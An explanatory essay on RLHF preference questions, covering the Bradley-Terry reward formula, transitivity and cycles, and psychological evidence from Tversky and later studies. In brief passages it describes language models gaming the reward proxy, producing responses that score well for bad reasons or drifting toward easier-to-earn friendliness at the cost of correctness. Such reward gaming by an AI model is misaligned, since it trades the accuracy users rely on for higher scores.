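# What the format of a preference question assumes about human values

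## How an answer to a preference question becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgements about their output. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to define with rules, such as whether an explanation is clear or a poem is good. They show an evaluator one or more responses to a prompt and ask for a judgement in a set format, such as which of two responses is better or how good one response is from 1 to 5. This request is called a preference question. The evaluator can be a person or an AI judge, a language model that answers in a person's place. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many of these answers to give any response a number, called its reward. The developers then train the language model to write responses that get high rewards.

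The format matters because it limits what the evaluator can express. Someone may find one reply kinder and another safer, and have no view on which is better overall. If the screen offers only two buttons, the evaluator has to click one, and the developers can't tell that click from one made by someone who was certain. Any formula that turns clicks into rewards has to fill in the missing information with an assumption about how people value things.

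### From question to trained model

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. The developers sample several responses to this prompt from a language model that already follows instructions. The model picks each word partly at random, so the responses differ. An evaluator sees some of them and answers a preference question. The developers repeat this process with many other prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on a family of NVIDIA models, describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs of responses, some from human annotators and some that the developers generated.

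The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer has been changed to output a single number, the reward, instead of a next word. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its output fits the data. For pairs of responses, the usual loss is small when the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large when it ranks them the wrong way round. The exact formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of the chance that one option beats another. Evaluators only click "left" or "right", and training infers the rewards by looking for numbers that make those clicks as probable as possible.

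In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce text like the responses that scored well. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. Lambert also warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what the developers want. A language model trained too hard for high rewards starts producing responses that score well for bad reasons, so developers add a penalty that keeps it close to the model it was at the start of this stage.

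Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization, trains the language model directly on the pairs. It solves the same optimisation problem and still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so the reward model's assumptions remain.

### Four ways to ask

Most preference questions belong to one of four formats, or mix them.

| Format | Sample question | What the answer contains |
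|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | "Here are two replies to the ibuprofen question. Which is better?" | A winner and a loser |
| Best-of-k choice | "Here are four replies. Which is the best?" | A winner, and three others in no order |
| Likert rating | "How good is this reply, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good)?" | One of five ordered categories |
| Critique | "What is good or bad in this reply?" | A written statement |

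*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, calls the plain choice between two responses the most common form in RLHF. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, a 2026 course lecture, calls this pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law". According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), early RLHF work on language models had people choose from a batch of four, and later projects moved to pairs. Image generators such as Midjourney still show several pictures and learn from the one the user picks. Such best-of-k choice differs from best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model, rather than an evaluator, picks from n outputs.

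Some formats combine comparison with rating. In HelpSteer3, a public dataset from NVIDIA, annotators compare two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). In its predecessor, HelpSteer2, annotators rate single responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A thumbs-up button amounts to a rating scale with two categories.

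The format the evaluator sees can also differ from the format the loss uses. For early versions of its Claude models, Anthropic asked annotators to compare two responses on an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. Lambert notes in the book's chapter on preference data that the reward model then trained on a binary signal, so slight and strong preferences counted the same. The UltraFeedback dataset started with scores for individual responses. Its makers paired the top-scoring response to each prompt with a random lower-scoring one, and the pair did not record how far apart the scores were. In both cases the developers discarded information about strength of preference that evaluators had supplied, so asking richer questions may not fix RLHF if training doesn't use the extra information.

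### Who answers the questions in 2026

Both people and AI judges supply preference labels, in proportions that companies mostly don't disclose. Lambert puts the price of a human label at about one dollar to more than ten dollars per prompt, and that of an AI judge's label at less than a cent. This difference has made AI judges routine in evaluation, where developers need many verdicts. Their use is more mixed in training data. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, cites research in which the best results came from sending the hard cases to people and most of the rest to an AI judge, and adds that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

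The same lecture passes on a rule of thumb that human answers are noisy but have little bias, while AI answers are consistent but have a lot of bias. If that is right, AI answers are cheaper but have the more troublesome flaw, because noise tends to cancel out over many answers and a bias they all share becomes part of the reward.

The limited information in company documents is consistent with this picture. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve its models. Anthropic relies heavily on AI judges for evaluation. Its Transparency Hub describes a test of political even-handedness in which one Claude model answers 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives and another Claude model grades the answers (Anthropic, 2026).

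NVIDIA's reports describe a third arrangement, in which human preferences are used to train a judge that then evaluates responses itself. The judge is a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives scores, so it is both an AI judge and a reward model. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), this model is rewarded during training for predicting the correct ranking of two responses and the correct helpfulness score for each. The training data include HelpSteer3 and votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a judge of this type to compare every possible pair of the responses that the language model writes to a prompt. Sixteen responses would make 120 pairs, too many for developers to pay people to read at every step of training. For each pair, the judge discusses the strengths and weaknesses of both responses,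 scores each for helpfulness, then ranks them. Its answer therefore contains a critique, two ratings and a comparison, and the developers still need a formula to turn it into one reward per response.

### What a format can take for granted

Four ideas recur in any discussion of these formats, and each has an everyday meaning close to its technical one.

Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. A reward model that gives each response one fixed number ranks responses transitively whether or not the evaluators did, because if A's reward is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. If the evaluators chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, at least one of those choices will not match the rewards.

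Completeness means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This rules out incomparability, where neither reply is better but they aren't equally good either, as when one reply to the ibuprofen question is blunt and thorough and the other is gentle and brief. Numerical rewards also rule out incomparability, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

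Both conditions come from the theory of utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity and two further conditions, a single utility function can represent them. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says RLHF relies on this result, but judges that essentially none of its conditions hold there, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the options are complex, and have many dimensions. He does not measure how often each problem occurs, and if the conditions fail only slightly, a single number may still summarize preferences reasonably well.

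Separability holds when the value one quality adds to a response does not depend on the response's other qualities. Warmth may violate it. A warm tone in a correct reply about ibuprofen reassures a worried patient, but in a dangerously wrong reply it may make the patient more likely to follow the advice. If so, the number of points given for warmth should change with the reply's accuracy.

The last distinction is between ordinal information, which identifies the better response, and cardinal information, which also measures how much better it is. A click on one of two replies is ordinal. The 2026 survey classifies ratings as cardinal feedback on the grounds that they capture the size of a preference. But ratings of 4 and 2 show how far apart two replies are only if the steps on the scale have known sizes, and otherwise they only put the replies in order.

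The survey's test on HelpSteer3 gives some evidence of how much cardinal answers add to a binary choice. It estimated how much each kind of feedback helps recover the annotators' aggregated preference. The binary choice held most of the information, and scores and written comments added only a little. But the test favored the binary choice, because the target was itself a preference between two responses. The survey concludes that a binary label or a single score is not enough for other aims, such as finding the step at which a chain of reasoning went wrong.

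### Three things an assumption can be

People who argue about RLHF often use "assumption" to mean different things. It can mean a claim about how people choose, such as that someone who prefers response A to B and B to C will seldom prefer C to A. Psychologists can test that claim, and it may be false. It can also mean a measurement convention, such as using five categories where seven would do, or averaging several scores into one. Conventions can be more or less convenient, but they are not true or false. Or it can mean a judgement about what should count as better, for example that a cold, correct medical answer is better than a warm one with a mistake in it. Experiments can inform that judgement, for instance by measuring how many patients act on the mistake, but they cannot settle it.

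Averaging scores can build a value judgement into training without anyone intending it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training a chat model with an AI judge that compares each response with a fixed response from another model, Gemma 4 31B-it. The developers score each response by the mean of the judge's scores on separate rubrics, instead of using one overall score. Suppose, for illustration, that two of the rubrics were correctness and friendliness, and that one response got 9 and 5 while another got 5 and 9. Both means are 7, so a point of friendliness makes up for a point of correctness. On a results page this is harmless, because anyone who cares more about correctness can look at the separate scores. In training, the reward depends only on the mean, so the model will drift towards whichever points are easier to gain. If friendliness is easier to improve than correctness,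 the model will become friendlier and, where the two conflict, less correct.

Going back to an overall score would still require the judge to weigh friendliness against correctness, and the weights would be harder to find.

In 2023, Lambert and colleagues traced the idea of measurable preference from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and listed what RLHF takes for granted. They identified four "assumptions", which are premises with a basis in academic theory, such as that all preferences can be quantified. They also identified six "presumptions", which are habits of practice. Practitioners presume, for example, that pairwise preferences "can suitably perform as a basis of human values", that one model can represent many users by aggregating their preferences, and that the reward remains a sound target when people's preferences change.

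Their list sorts premises by where they came from, but not by kind. The difference matters for the presumption about pairwise preferences, which reads like a factual claim about human values. In practice it works as a convention. Developers reduce answers to a chosen and a rejected response because, as the 2023 paper itself points out, such data are easy to optimise. Once a language model has trained on the result, the presumption also works as a judgement about which responses are better. Evidence that people's choices are inconsistent would count against the factual claim, but it would not by itself show a developer what to reward instead.

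We can trace these assumptions through the formulas with a small invented example. A model gives three answers to a medical question, and each answer has one score out of ten for accuracy and another for warmth.

| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 8 |

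## Pairwise comparison and the single reward scale

Suppose 100 evaluators each compare answers A and B from this table, and 70 choose A. The Bradley-Terry model turns that result into two rewards. It starts by giving each answer a positive strength, s, and makes A's chance of winning equal to its share of the total:

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Strengths of 7 and 3 would give A its 70%. But a neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so reward models use a version in which the strength is e^r, the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the reward r. Any value of r then gives a positive strength. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength leaves

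P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Its only input is the difference between the two rewards. Its inverse converts any share of the votes into the matching reward difference, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds.

| Share who choose A over B | Odds | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
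| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 84.5% | 5.4 to 1 | 1.69 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Developers rarely have 100 votes on one pair. They have a long list of pairs, many with a single verdict each. The probability that training maximises is that of the whole list, a product with one factor for each comparison. Lambert derives the loss from it in two steps: take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, then reverse the sign, so that the most probable list has the lowest total. Each pair contributes

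loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected) = ln(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points below. The loss never reaches zero, so for a pair with one verdict, widening the gap in the chosen response's favour always lowers it further. A large network could keep lowering the loss by memorising the list of comparisons. According to Lambert, developers usually train on the data only once to avoid such overfitting.

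### Where the randomness comes from

The formula gives a probability, so something about the choice has to be random. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an option makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, and that these impressions follow a bell curve. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula for ranking by paired comparisons in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same ratio of strengths from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available.

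*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out what this tradition implies for RLHF. In this account, each response has one true value. An annotator perceives that value plus a personal error, and picks the response with the higher total. The choice is random because the question might have gone to a different annotator with different errors. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Ordinary bell-curve errors give Thurstone's version, and the two are hard to tell apart except when one option nearly always wins.

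Sun and colleagues add that the same formula follows if the randomness lies in the comparison rather than in the annotator. A 70% share for A could therefore mean that 70% of people firmly prefer A, or that everyone leans slightly towards A and wavers. Bradley-Terry gives both cases a reward gap of 0.85.

The size of the errors also sets the unit of reward. If the same evaluators became more consistent, the vote shares would move away from 50% and every gap in reward would grow, even though the responses were the same.

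The scale has no natural zero. Rewards of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3 for three responses predict the same choices as 102.0, 101.2 and 100.3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that the training data constrain only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the added constant can differ from one prompt to the next. A reward of 4 for a reply about ibuprofen and 1 for a poem therefore does not mean that the reply is better. Reinforcement learning algorithms that compare each response's reward with the average for its prompt cancel the constant. If a developer instead keeps every training example with a reward above 3, the constant can affect which examples are kept.

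Evaluators could put responses to different prompts on one reward scale by comparing them with each other. Sun and colleagues tried this in simulation and got better reward models, mainly because two responses to the same prompt are often too similar for a comparison to be informative. Their simulated annotator could compare any two responses, but it is less clear what a person would mean by preferring a reply about ibuprofen to a poem.

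### Log-odds have to add

A ranking only has to be transitive, but Bradley-Terry also constrains how often each option wins, because reward gaps add up. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, each gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.847. The gap between A and C must then be about 1.69, which means A has to beat C about 84.5% of the time.

Suppose evaluators choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 75% of the time. These preferences aren't irrational, since A is the favourite, C comes last, and the margin between those two is the widest. But no three rewards can reproduce all three percentages. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit predicts 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 79% for A over C, so each prediction is off by about four points.

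*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the exact condition. A set of rewards can reproduce the data if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, meaning every chain of comparisons that ends at the response where it began. A step from a loser to a winner counts as negative. In the example, the sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 1.10, or about 0.6, so the preferences fail the test even though they are transitive.

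### What the fit does with a cycle

Suppose that A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. Real people may or may not choose this way, but minimizing the loss will still assign rewards to A, B and C.

When the loss is at its minimum, the model predicts each response's actual total number of wins. With 100 votes on each pair, A wins 70 against B and 30 against C, for a total of 100 out of 200. B and C also win 100 each. Three equal rewards predict exactly these totals, and they are the only solution because the minimum is unique up to an added constant. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if the evaluators had no preferences, even though they had a clear preference on each pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.611 for a model that predicted the actual percentages.

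In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that, in general, when no rewards fit the data, training finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the observed ones. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the pairs according to how often each appears in the data.

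So the answer depends on how often the developers happened to collect each pair. Suppose the evaluators' preferences form the same cycle, but the developers show A against B eight times as often as either other pair. The fit now has to get that pair roughly right, and it predicts 66% for A over B. The resulting order is A, C, B, even though evaluators chose B over C 70% of the time.

### Frequency read as strength

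A vote share measures how reliably people pick one response over another. The formula converts it into how much better that response is, but people can reliably pick a response that is only slightly better, even when their preferences contain no cycle.

Evaluators might compare two pairs of replies to the ibuprofen question. In the first pair, the replies are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one, and 95% of evaluators choose the other. In the second pair, one reply gets the maximum dose wrong, but it is friendly and the error is hard to spot, so only 60% choose the correct reply. These percentages give a reward gap of 2.94 for the spelling mistake and 0.41 for the dosing mistake. Reinforcement learning would then give the language model about seven times as much reward for fixing the spelling as for fixing the dose.

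Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Bradley-Terry assigns a small gap to both. In Xing's model, the log-odds equal the true difference in value multiplied by the attention the evaluator gives it, plus a term for habits such as favouring a familiar format. Constant attention only changes the scale of the fitted values, but attention that varies from pair to pair can make the fitted order wrong even when the majority prefers the better response in every pair.

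In an invented example, evaluators cast 100 votes on each pair of three replies. Reply X is accurate but badly laid out, Y is tidy but less accurate, and Z is badly laid out and the least accurate. Layout is easier to see than accuracy. X beats Y 51 to 49 and Z 55 to 45, while Y beats Z 95 to 5. If accuracy matters most, the majority chose the better reply in every pair. But X has 106 wins and Y has 144. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by total wins, as the Borda count voting rule does. It therefore ranks Y first and predicts a 64% chance that Y beats X.

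More votes of the same kind would not correct this, because Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate a small difference from a large one that few people noticed. Other measurements, such as response times, might help. In a dataset of perceptual judgements that Xing analyses, response times carried information about the size of the difference that single choices did not.

People can also disagree because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations behind two public datasets. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where all the preferences were slight. Most disagreements came from matters such as length, format or an ambiguous prompt rather than annotators' mistakes. By the formula, these divided pairs should get small reward gaps, but the reward models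 that Zhang and colleagues trained gave them gaps similar to those of pairs on which annotators agreed.

Part of the reason is that developers often keep only the majority's choice, which reduces a three-to-one vote to a plain win. But the problem remained when the researchers trained on every annotator's label, probably because a reward model estimates the vote share for each pair from other pairs with similar features. If longer replies usually win, a longer reply gets a higher reward, even on prompts where people disagree about length. The model therefore often bases the strength of a preference on how frequently a feature wins across the dataset.

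### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues accept that the probabilities may be inaccurate but argue that this need not matter. Someone who uses a reward model to pick the best of several outputs needs only their order, so any rewards that preserve the true order lead to the same pick, even if the gaps between them are distorted. They call preserving this order "order consistency" and show that Bradley-Terry is only one way to aim for it. Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's score is used as the reward.

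They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs, using small language models (Gemma 2B and 7B and Llama 3 8B) and two datasets of prompts. An existing reward model stood in for a human annotator, with noise added so that between 5% and 38% of its labels were wrong. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the annotator model scored that response. The classifier generally did better, and Bradley-Terry did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

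This is decent evidence that developers don't need the Bradley-Terry loss to get a useful ranking. It is weaker evidence that assuming a single scale is harmless, because the simulated annotator's labels were noisy versions of a single set of rewards, so there was always a true order to find. If the preferences really formed a cycle, neither method could produce a ranking consistent with all of them.

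The test also used best-of-n sampling, where the size of the gaps between rewards makes no difference. The gaps do matter in reinforcement learning, which raises the average reward. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A language model that always gives the middle response averages 1, and so does one that alternates between the best and the worst. If the top reward is 10 instead, the order stays the same, but the alternating model averages 5. Pukdee and colleagues also cite several studies from 2025 suggesting that language models learn more effectively from rewards with more variance. Two reward models with identical rankings can therefore produce different chatbots.

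### The reward as a probability

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, defend the formula differently. They suppose that an annotator has an implicit probability distribution over responses and chooses between two responses in proportion to their probabilities. This is Luce's rule, with probabilities as the strengths. Given enough data, e^r is then proportional to the annotator's probability for each response, so training a reward model becomes density estimation, or estimating a distribution from samples.

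On this reading, it is no longer obvious that a language model should maximise reward. If answers A and B have strengths 7 and 3, a model that maximises reward always gives A, while one that matches the distribution gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. Matching the distribution might suit a question with more than one good answer.

This reading depends on people choosing by Luce's rule, and Dumoulin and colleagues describe a case where it fails. A long text has a lower probability than a short one because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. They simulated an annotator whose distribution consisted of long sentences, and under Luce's rule the annotator preferred short sentences to long ones about 97% of the time. A correction for length fixes this, but it adds an assumption about how people choose.

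In one simulation, two people rate coffee. One likes it iced and the other likes it hot, and the data do not record who made each choice. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither wants. Similarly, after training on the mixed choices of one simulated annotator who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones, a language model wrote more medium-length sentences than either would have. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both.

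Even where the formula fits, the strengths may not be the probabilities a developer wants. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) considers language models that predict what will happen in a situation. If training compares the actual outcome with alternatives, an outcome's score reflects how often it wins those comparisons, not how often it occurs.

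Data can also fit the Bradley-Terry model well without reflecting anyone's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit is exact whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the chosen source and its probability under the rejected source. A developer who labels a strong model's outputs as chosen and a weak model's as rejected gets data with no contradictions, even though no one has evaluated the responses. If the strong model also uses more bullet points than the weak one, they will raise the reward too.

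### Tests on real comparisons

Most direct tests of the Bradley-Terry formula use games or Arena because the same competitors meet many times. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) examined eight datasets, including chess, tennis, Go and Arena votes on 129 language models. If Bradley-Terry were true, adding information from a separate part of the data should not improve its predictions by more than chance would. It did in all eight datasets, so they rejected Bradley-Terry for each one.

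Tang and colleagues then compared predictions. Elo, the chess rating system, gives each player one number and updates it after every game according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Its average loss on Arena was 0.6607, slightly lower than the 0.6611 for a system that gave each model several numbers and could represent cycles, and the 0.6619 for one that tracked a separate win rate for every pair. Elo and similar one-number systems also did best on six of the seven games. Tang and colleagues attribute this largely to sparse data, because richer models have more to estimate and often too few games to estimate it from. A test on a very large sample can also reject a formula for errors too small to matter, and the formula's errors on Arena seem to have been small.

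The size of the error varies by domain. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025), a model that allows cycles correctly predicted 76.6% of StarCraft II results, compared with 71.3% for Bradley-Terry, but Bradley-Terry did slightly better on tennis. The StarCraft result is not very surprising, because players choose strategies that counter one another.

Arena votes contain some circularity, and Xing found more of it than sampling noise would explain. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) names three early open models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy, whose raw win rates against one another violate even the weakest form of transitivity, though this can happen by chance. In the same data, one model still beat every other model.

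Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (*Similar Models, Broken Odds*, 2026) found a more specific pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes. They suspected that the formula would fail for near-copies. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this problem in 1960, using the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. Someone may reliably prefer one recording to the other because the two differ in only a few details, yet be torn between either one and something quite different. The ease of comparing the recordings then looks like a difference in their quality.

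The votes support this. Based on their results against other models, Llama 3 70B should beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of the votes that are not ties, but it won 64.7%. Across all pairs of versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as Bradley-Terry predicts, relative to unrelated models. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A smaller dataset from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction. Correcting for the effect moved no model more than three places on the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The single scale therefore produces a nearly correct ranking but understates the difference between a new version of a model and the old one, which is often what a developer wants to know.

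Researchers can test AI judges' choices in the same way. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) reports fewer signs of misfit after truncating the comparison data, and cautions that where misfit remains, the scores do not recover a true order. A good fit after truncation is therefore poor evidence that the judge's original choices fit well.

These results do not carry over directly to reward models, because Arena scores a language model across thousands of prompts, while a reward model scores a single response to a single prompt. Bakshi and colleagues suspect that the near-copy effect also appears in reward models, since developers often ask evaluators to compare two samples from the same language model. When they checked a dataset of human preferences between summaries, log-odds for such pairs were 1.17 times as large as expected, but the effect was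 not clear in the training portion alone. A decisive test would need many independent votes on each pair of responses, and most preference datasets have only one or a few.

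## Whether one person's choices are transitive

Suppose an evaluator comparing the three answers in the running example cares most about accuracy but doesn't trust a one-point difference. If two answers differ by more than one point in accuracy, the evaluator picks the more accurate one. Otherwise, the evaluator picks the warmer one.

A and B are one point apart in accuracy (8 and 7), so B beats A on warmth. B and C are also one point apart, so C beats B on warmth. A and C are two points apart, so A beats C on accuracy.

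The evaluator followed one rule throughout and made no mistakes. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that one quality comes first, like the first letter of a word in a dictionary, and "semiorder" means that small differences in it count as ties. Tversky's example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. The employer treats two applicants whose scores are within three points as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. The rule is most tempting when the important quality is hard to measure, as accuracy often is in a chatbot's answers.

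When choices among three answers form a cycle, as in the earlier example, the Bradley-Terry fit can give all three the same reward. How much this matters depends on whether people actually make cyclic choices.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky tested the rule with five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but added 1/24 to the chance of winning, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The average winnings rose from $1.46 for the first gamble to $1.83 for the last. Each gamble's card gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance only as a black sector on a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose the higher payoff between neighbouring gambles and the better chance between distant ones.

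Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who mostly chose the higher payoff when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better chance of winning when comparing the first and last. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers. The first student's choices were as follows.

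| Steps between the two gambles | How often Subject 1 chose the higher payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% |
| 2 | 70%, 65%, 60% |
| 3 | 45%, 40% |
| 4 | 15% |

People do not always answer the same question the same way, so Tversky needed a version of transitivity that allows some inconsistency. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if someone chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, they also choose X over Z at least half the time. Subject 1 chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 one 70% of the time and the $4.50 gamble over the $4.00 one 60% of the time, but chose $5.00 over $4.00 only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity in this way, and Tversky's statistical test rejected it for five.

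The students did not notice that their choices were intransitive. When Tversky explained transitivity to them afterwards, they were almost certain that they had satisfied it. One accurately described the semiorder rule as his own method but still doubted that it could lead to a cycle.

Five out of eight is not an estimate of how common cycles are, because Tversky selected students who already showed the pattern and designed the gambles to produce it. When 36 other students took a similar screening test, 13 met the criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did with gambles whose chances of winning differed more. Tversky said he was asking whether reliable cycles can occur at all.

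The task in a second experiment was more like judging responses. Students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. Of the 36 students, 15 passed the screening, and 31% of their triples were cyclic, compared with about 20% expected under weak stochastic transitivity. However, the instructions said that intellect would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which nearly recommends the semiorder. Annotation guidelines that put accuracy first and describe it as hard to judge could have a similar effect.

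### Cycles without ignoring anything

The semiorder discards information because it ignores a one-point difference in accuracy. Tversky also described a more general process, the additive difference model, which can produce cycles even when the evaluator uses all the information. The evaluator takes the difference between two options on each quality, decides how much that difference matters, and adds up the results.

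In the running example, an evaluator might halve differences in warmth but square differences in accuracy, because they think big errors are disproportionately bad. A then gets 1 point for accuracy and B gets 1.5 for warmth, so B beats A. B and C differ by the same amounts, so C beats B. But when A is compared with C, A gets 4 points for accuracy and C gets only 3 for warmth, so A beats C and the choices again form a cycle.

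Tversky proved that when options differ on three or more qualities, this process guarantees transitive choices only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. With two qualities, differences don't have to count in proportion to their size, but the same rule must apply to both qualities, apart from a change of units.

How the options appear may affect which process people use. Tversky expected people to form an overall value for each option when they see the options one at a time, and to compare the options quality by quality when they see the qualities one at a time. Choices based on overall values can't form a cycle. Asking an evaluator to compare two responses on accuracy, then warmth, then length could therefore encourage cycles that judging each response separately would avoid.

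### Someone who changes criteria

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argued that Tversky's results could come from people whose preferences were transitive every time they chose. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in three different buildings. On any one day, distance puts the three places in a consistent order. The cycle that makes her seem irrational appears only in the averages, just as majority votes can form a cycle when every voter has a consistent ranking.

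An evaluator who cares about accuracy in the morning and tone in the afternoon could make choices that look circular. A test of weak stochastic transitivity can't distinguish this evaluator from one whose preferences really are circular.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used a different test, the triangle inequality. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If a transitive ranking lies behind every choice, the rankings that put A above B and those that put B above C must overlap at least 80% of the time. In that overlap A is also above C, so the person has to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general,

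P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Equivalently, the three probabilities around a cycle can't add up to more than 2. The advisor's two-thirds shares add up to exactly 2, so changing criteria can still explain them. The cycle of 70% preferences used earlier to illustrate the Bradley-Terry fit adds up to 2.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce it.

For five gambles there are 20 such inequalities. Subject 1 broke six of them slightly, with a left-hand side of at most 1.15. With only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily account for violations that small (p = 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues found a statistically significant violation for only one of Tversky's eight students. They also cite a 1985 paper in which Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in Tversky's test and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity.

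They then reanalysed data from more than 20 other studies. Among 107 data sets that combined choices from different participants, four broke the inequalities significantly, about as many as expected by chance. Because combined data reveal little about any one person, they also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 20 choices per pair in three sets of gambles, one of which had prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Only two of the 54 resulting data sets broke the inequalities significantly, both from the same student. The test was sensitive enough to detect about 77% of randomly chosen violations in simulations.

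Passing the test does not prove that someone's preferences are transitive. An evaluator who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A half the time, and the reverse the other half, will choose each answer 50% of the time in every pair. These choices satisfy every triangle inequality, even though none of them came from a transitive ranking.

### Asking twice

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and several co-authors looked for cycles that people repeat. Someone with a firm ranking of three options who makes a random mistake in 10% of choices will produce a cycle about 9% of the time, and the same cycle twice in a row less than 1% of the time. In 2015 Birnbaum and Diecidue reported that very few people repeat a cycle, and concluded that error explains most of the cycles in earlier studies.

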